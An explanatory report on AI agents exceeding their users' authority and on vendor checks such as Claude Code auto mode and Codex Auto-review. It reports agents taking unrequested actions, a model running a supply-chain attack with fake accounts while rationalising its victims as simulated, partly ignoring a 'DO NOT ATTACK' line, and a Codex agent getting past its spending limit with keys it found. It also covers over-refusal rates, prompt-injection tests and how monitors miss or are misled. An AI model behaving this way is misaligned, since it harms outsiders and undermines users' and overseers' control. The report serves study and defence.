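Explicit rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that specified whether to act or ask, and they chose correctly at least 97% of the time. The designer could tell her agent to ask before changing where the shop stores customer data. But she would have to foresee that risk, and the question would reach her on a busy afternoon, when she might simply approve the change.

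An agent also has to ask a question that the user can answer. If the question offers two options, a user who taps "allow" has not told the agent which one she wants. When Pochampally replied to the models' questions with a plain "yes", the models went ahead after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, 65% of questions that offered an alternative and 33% of questions about timing.

### Overreach in one run in five

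In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina measured how often working agents exceed their instructions. They began with 44 documented cases and wrote down, for each, the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the instruction. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

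The study adapted the cases into 286 tasks and ran each with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software. The agents could always finish without overreaching, but nothing stopped them from overreaching. They did so in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

These rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone too far. They may also miss some overreach, since only actions listed for each task counted as overreach. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts on overreach agreed with 97.

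Agents overreached about as often with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low effort (19.3%). In matched tasks, they overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They overreached more often under ordinary pressures in the instructions or surroundings (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted for them to find (17.6%).

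Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. Consulting the user may not have caused it, because whatever leads an agent to ask in a given run might also make it more careful.

The simulated user in this study rejected every overreaching action the agent proposed. Real users may be more lenient, as Yan's participants were. Once a user approves an action, it no longer exceeds her authority, but her approval doesn't protect anyone else the action affects.

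### What developers tell models to do

Customers need a different kind of protection if the designer knows about a danger and wants to go ahead anyway. Three companies have published rules or draft rules relevant to what a model should do in that situation.

Anthropic's rules give the model the most room to object. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, and the company uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that the constitution actively encourages Claude to refuse when its values are at stake. The article quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

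The comparison draws on the idea that abuses of power have usually needed many people, some of whom could refuse. An agent that did all their work and always complied would remove that obstacle, as compliant models did for small-scale cheating in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI has been more reluctant to let a model act on its own view of the public good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command, made up of the company's published rules and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. Users' instructions still have limits, as one aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent models from causing serious harm "to users or others".

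OpenAI reorganised these rules around five values in October 2026, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and harm minimisation is one of the other values. Models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct of September 2026 puts the most weight on stopping. It ranks human control above finishing a task, requires models to accept shutdown, and tells them to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

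None of these principles alone settles the designer's case. A leak of a small shop's customer addresses is not a seizure of power, and people could disagree about whether it is serious harm. Under OpenAI's and Microsoft's approaches, her customers' protection depends largely on whether the company has set a boundary that covers them. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model recognising the harm and acting on that judgement.

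### A security test that reached a real project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a mistake in the instructions had also put the intended solution off limits, so an honest solution was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

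In the worst run, the model tried a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software the target is expected to download. It chose a GitHub project whose developers weren't involved in the exercise, submitted malicious code, and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It wrote to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes AISI as saying that the maintainer spotted the code and refused it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

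The incident shows that a model may harm third parties even when its user does not want to harm them. It does not show whether a model would refuse a harmful order, because AISI had not asked for any of this.

### Recognising harm and attacking anyway

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained its behaviour. They recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and made up to 16 edits to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

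After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even after all 16 edits, it attacked in every run when it resumed the task. Of the six other models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

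Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often concluded that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a person using a coding assistant would have the same file. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable.

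Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the bias probably favours completing the assigned task. They had little information about the model's training, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. If they are right, an agent is not fully independent either, because training may push it towards finishing the job much as the unpaid invoice pushes the designer. Its explanations could also falsely reassure her, since she would read that the people affected were not real and might be unable to check.

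### An instruction not to attack

In one version of these experiments, the edited summary also included the words "DO NOT ATTACK". This was the closest they came to testing whether a model stops when told to. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Models might obey a direct message from the user more reliably than a line in a summary. On a long task, however, an earlier instruction lasts only if the summary includes it, and Summer Yue's instruction to wait was left out. The AISI result suggests that models will not always follow an instruction even when the summary includes it.

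### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They read the models' written reasoning to see why the other runs ended without an attempt.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
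| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently with real ones.

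GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because it gave up mainly because of practical obstacles. A more capable model might have overcome them, and an easier target might have had fewer. All eight models were doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and the experiments do not show how often an agent would harm outsiders while repairing a website.

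### Whether an agent should overrule its user

The case for letting an agent refuse is strongest where the people at risk have no other protection. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only four clearly described an independent check on the result, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Even so, the designer's customers would probably not learn of the exposed file in time to object, while her agent could refuse before the file was created.

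But an agent may be wrong about the harm or lack context that the user has. In DelegationBench, the models declined to act in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where most of the students would have let them go ahead. Many of those responses were requests for permission, which take the user a few seconds to answer. A mistaken refusal, however, could lose the designer her client. It could also affect far more people than one employee's bad judgement, because everyone who uses the same model may get the same refusal. That strengthens OpenAI's worry about a company settling moral questions for its users.

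How much control the user loses depends on what the agent does after it objects. If it only declines to publish the code, the designer loses time but can still decide to publish it herself or give the job to another model. The argument for refusal does not justify emailing her customers or locking her out of the site. The agent would then be overreaching on the customers' behalf, and its reasoning about who was real might be as poor as Mythos 5's.

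If an agent refuses, the designer can look for a more compliant model, which makes refusal tolerable for her but a weak protection for her customers. A refusal that named the public file would still tell her something she had missed, but if she would have fixed the file once she knew about it, a warning would have been enough. The dispute over refusal is about the user who reads the warning and tells the agent to publish anyway.

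## Checks run by the vendor

If the user tells the agent to publish anyway and the agent agrees, the vendor may still be able to stop it. Some vendors automatically check the actions an agent proposes, and they can also monitor accounts or add safeguards to payments. These measures help prevent actions that the user never wanted but might have approved without reading. They are much less effective when the user knowingly wants the action, because under most of them, a clear instruction from the user counts as permission.

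### How auto mode decides

Auto mode in Claude Code began as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions, and in October the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Actions that only read files go ahead, and so do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python program, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
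2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead unchecked, since the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged and clears the actions it considers harmless.
4. If the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method, not a way round the block.
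5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where no user can answer, it stops.

The checking model reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent's arguments could not sway the decision. Leaving out the output helps against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. But the check sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If a user asks Claude to cancel her job and Claude tries to cancel job 123, nothing in the material being checked shows whether Claude looked that number up or made it up.

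The default settings contain more than twenty rules that block actions such as permanently deleting data, turning off logging, searching for passwords the task did not call for, and skipping a safety check before publishing. Anthropic tested an early version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
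| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the checking model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

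### What the user can authorise

By default, auto mode never approves sending code, passwords or other secrets outside the systems the user trusts. To send them, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. She can override the other blocking rules with exceptions in her settings or a message that specifically describes the action. For example, Claude may overwrite a project's history if she asks it to, but a request to tidy up the project is not enough.

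According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user who writes her own list of absolute rules without including the defaults removes even the built-in one. But a default rule blocks the agent from changing its own permissions. The check also ignores auto mode settings stored inside a project, so a downloaded project cannot loosen the user's settings.

The web designer's faulty repair would probably have passed the vendor's checks. Claude would have written the new code by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Auto mode also lets Claude send changes to the project's own online repository, though it checks them for dangers such as passwords in the code. Publishing to the live shop might count as a production release, which a default rule blocks, but the designer could clear that by explicitly asking for it. The shop would then start writing addresses to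 the public file when the next customer paid, after the agent had finished. The checking model might detect the problem in the code, but its rules mostly cover what the agent does, not how the finished program will behave. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Auto-review in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to a website, a second agent decides whether to allow it.

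In an example based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
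| Actions it checks | Shell commands, web requests and other actions that no fixed rule allows | Actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the checking model reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their output |
| After repeated refusals | Manual approval, after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends, after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
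| How the user can get past a refusal | Ask for the exact action, add an exception or change mode | Approve one retry, rewrite the policy or change mode |

Auto-review can restrict the user a little more than the last row suggests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, a retried action goes through the reviewer again, and the reviewer can refuse it a second time if its policy doesn't let the user approve that kind of action. But the user can edit the policy on her own computer, unless an employer's settings take precedence.

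On artificial test cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injection attempts aimed at stealing secrets, uploading data or running an attacker's code. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering with data, though the researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Actions allowed inside the sandbox do not trigger a review, so Codex could have written the designer's faulty code without being reviewed.

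The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whether or not a model detects the danger. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into such limits than into supervising individual actions, reasoning that any probabilistic check will miss something.

### Payments, returns and rules in Muse and Dots

Muse's Sentinel has to stop a wider range of mistakes, because a personal agent also handles messages and money. According to SiliconANGLE, it compares whatever leaves the user's virtual machine with existing permissions. Sheasha (2026) adds in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent cannot override Sentinel, and that separate models inspect requests to Muse's main model and its replies. These checks all run outside the part of the machine where the agent works, so an attacker who took control of the agent would not automatically control them.

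Purchases get the most protection. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each one needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes one-time card numbers that keep the real card hidden. Eligible purchases also come with free returns, a return guarantee and cover for lost or damaged items. Of the features in Meta's announcement, returns come closest to letting the user undo what the agent did. The announcement does not mention a spending limit.

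These safeguards protect the person who would lose the money, and she already has the best reason to be careful. They would not have helped the man who crossed Toronto to collect Matt Robb's keyboard, because sending someone a home address involves no payment and cannot be undone. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating the case in late September.

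OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each dot, Custom Rules that let users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Spending limits may come through payment companies. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership that could let coding agents buy extra services within limits set by the user, but Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the companies did not yet know exactly how this would look to users.

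Another company could also enforce the user's limits. Under a proposal in Fortune (2026), the agent's vendor would sign a digital record of what the user had approved, and the retailer would check that record at checkout. If the user had said "compare prices but don't buy", the retailer would refuse the sale even if the agent had access to the user's card. The check would not depend on the vendor catching its own agent's mistake, although a retailer usually wants the sale to go through.

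In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, security specialist Hed Kovetz said that companies had rushed these products to market without enough protection, and that he would not give Muse or Dots access to his email or bank details. Anyone can report a weakness to Meta for a reward of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. These testers earn money by finding faults, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who could lose business by reporting them. But Meta decides which reports are valid, and a bounty for security holes may not cover mistakes an agent makes because it misunderstands its user.

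### Harm in real Claude Code sessions

Anthropic has published some evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, it collected Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the harm done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting records from a live database.

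Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Or people may have chosen auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which would make it look less safe than it is. The study with 1,053 testers avoided this problem by comparing people and auto mode on the same commands.

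The comparison also depends on how the system flags sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and serious, unrequested harm occurs in 63 of them. If the system catches all the harmful sessions but flags 1,000 sessions in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the harmful share of flagged sessions will be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out.

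Grading by a model adds more uncertainty. Tests of AI reviewers have shown that models often miss the same faults, so any harm that both Claude and the grader missed would not be counted. The grader also had to judge what the user had asked for, which is the question auto mode most often gets wrong. The published comparison excludes harm that users explicitly requested, so it can show whether auto mode restrains an agent that goes beyond the user's request, but not whether it restrains a user who knowingly puts other people at risk.

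In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. A tired person might well have approved the upload, because it looked like progress on the task she had set.

### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also brought in two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic advice and a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then retested the check, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

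On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more useful, because Anthropic could adjust the check to catch the attacks it had already seen. If the old miss rate on the unseen set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%. These attacks were more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

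Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in both Anthropic's product and OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models with permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
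| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so it had little left to stop. The test is better evidence for Auto-review, which reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's model by about 69%. Even with Auto-review, that model was more exposed than Claude was with no checks. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and all the models faced them in the same browser set-up, without either company's browser protections. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

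In both cases, the vendor commissioned or arranged the test of its own product and announced the result. The numbers may still be right, and using unseen attacks helped guard against tuning the product to the test. But Anthropic could choose what the tests covered, and Trajectory Labs measured attacks that would harm the user. Neither company tested whether auto mode protects strangers from actions the user has asked for.

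### Monitoring, delays and trusted contacts

A vendor checking a single action has to decide within seconds, but it can also look for patterns across a whole session or account and act later. Anthropic says its safeguards include enforcing its policies in real time and identifying new kinds of misuse. The flagged sessions in the auto mode comparison came from a system of this kind. The system finds some harmful sessions, but Anthropic does not report how many it misses, how often a person reads a flagged session, or whether anyone repairs the damage.

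When harm is rare, human reviewers have to read many harmless sessions to find each harmful one. Suppose 100 of a million sessions expose strangers' private data, and a monitor flags 80 of those along with 1% of the harmless sessions. Reviewers would have about 10,080 sessions to read, and for each harmful one they found, they would read the private work of 125 people who had done nothing wrong. A more precise monitor would reduce both the workload and the intrusion on privacy, but it would need to detect a fault like the designer's, which looks like an ordinary repair to a web page.

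A delay before an irreversible action would be simpler. The agent could hold files for a day before deleting them, or wait ten minutes before sending an email. William Baude would still have had his lecture notes when he came back from lunch. But a delay only helps if somebody looks again before it ends. The designer had already decided that the page worked, and because her client was losing sales, she would also have had a good reason to skip the wait.

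OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in ChatGPT in May 2026. An equivalent for agents might let the designer nominate a friend to approve any change that affects customer data. The friend would not be billing for the work, but he would need to see and understand some of it, and the designer would have to be prevented from removing him during a disagreement. There seems to be little published evidence on whether account monitoring, delays or nominated contacts reduce the harm that agents do.

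OpenAI also has the user supervise the agent. The help page for ChatGPT agent, a feature that acts on websites, describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires supervision on certain sites. OpenAI warns that these do not remove all the risk. They keep the user present but do not give her a second reviewer.

### Whether a vendor can be an independent reviewer

Unlike a lone user, a vendor can check the agent at any hour, notice an attack spreading across thousands of accounts, and build its product so that the agent can't switch the check off. The user usually still can, for example by leaving auto mode in Claude Code with one keyboard shortcut or by choosing full access in Codex.

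In Claude Code, a company's administrator can forbid an action in a way that no employee can override. In OpenAI's workspace agents, administrators decide which apps and actions are available to everyone, according to OpenAI's security overview. These controls can therefore provide an independent check on employees in a large company, but almost no independent check on the designer, because she is her own administrator.

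The vendor has mixed incentives. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it promotes the feature as a way to leave Claude working for hours. Longer sessions use more of the service it sells. But Anthropic would lose customers after a well-publicised disaster, and it no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing the check uses, which removes one reason for them to turn it off.

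A lenient check can also be safer than a strict one if more people keep it on. Suppose a strict check misses 5% of dangerous actions but annoys 40% of users into switching it off, while a lenient one misses 15% and 5% of users switch it off. If every dangerous action gets through when the check is off, the strict check lets through 43% overall and the lenient one about 19%. Trębacz and colleagues argue similarly for Auto-review, because frustrated users were turning to full access or writing very broad permissions. But a company that only wanted longer sessions would also prefer a lenient check, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which reason led to a particular setting.

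Gear Live (2026) criticizes Muse because Meta built both the agent and Sentinel, runs them on its own servers and writes the record of what the agent did, so users have to trust the company to enforce its rules against itself. The article cites Meta's history of privacy violations, which includes a $5 billion penalty in 2019. The encryption Meta has promised would address part of the privacy concern.

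Vendors have less control over agents on the user's own computer. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reported that when his Codex session reached its limit in July 2026, the agent wrote its own program to keep working through a pay-as-you-go service, which cost $453 in one day. The folder it was working in contained access keys for OpenAI and Google models. This is one person's account, and he accepted some of the blame for trusting Codex as he had trusted another product. If it is accurate, the vendor's limit applied to the subscription but didn't stop the agent, because the keys in the folder let it continue.

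### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have recently gained more opportunity to check the vendors themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. It compared the six to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

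OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements make the verdict somewhat independent of the company. An assessor who does not profit from longer sessions could examine whether the vendor accurately reports how many dangerous actions a check misses, or whether commercial pressure has made the check too lenient. The assessors still depend on the companies for access, and their influence probably comes mostly from what they publish. They are more independent than Gujarat's old auditors, but less independent than the auditors under the reform, whose assignments and pay did not depend on the plants.

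An assessor at Anthropic might find that auto mode rarely examines how finished code behaves, and the company might then improve it for everyone. The assessor would not normally read the designer's four hundred lines before she published them, just as a bank examiner tests a bank's payment controls without asking whether a particular customer should have made a payment. Her session might later appear in a sample if she had agreed to share her data and the assessor had access to such records, but by then the customers' addresses would already be online.
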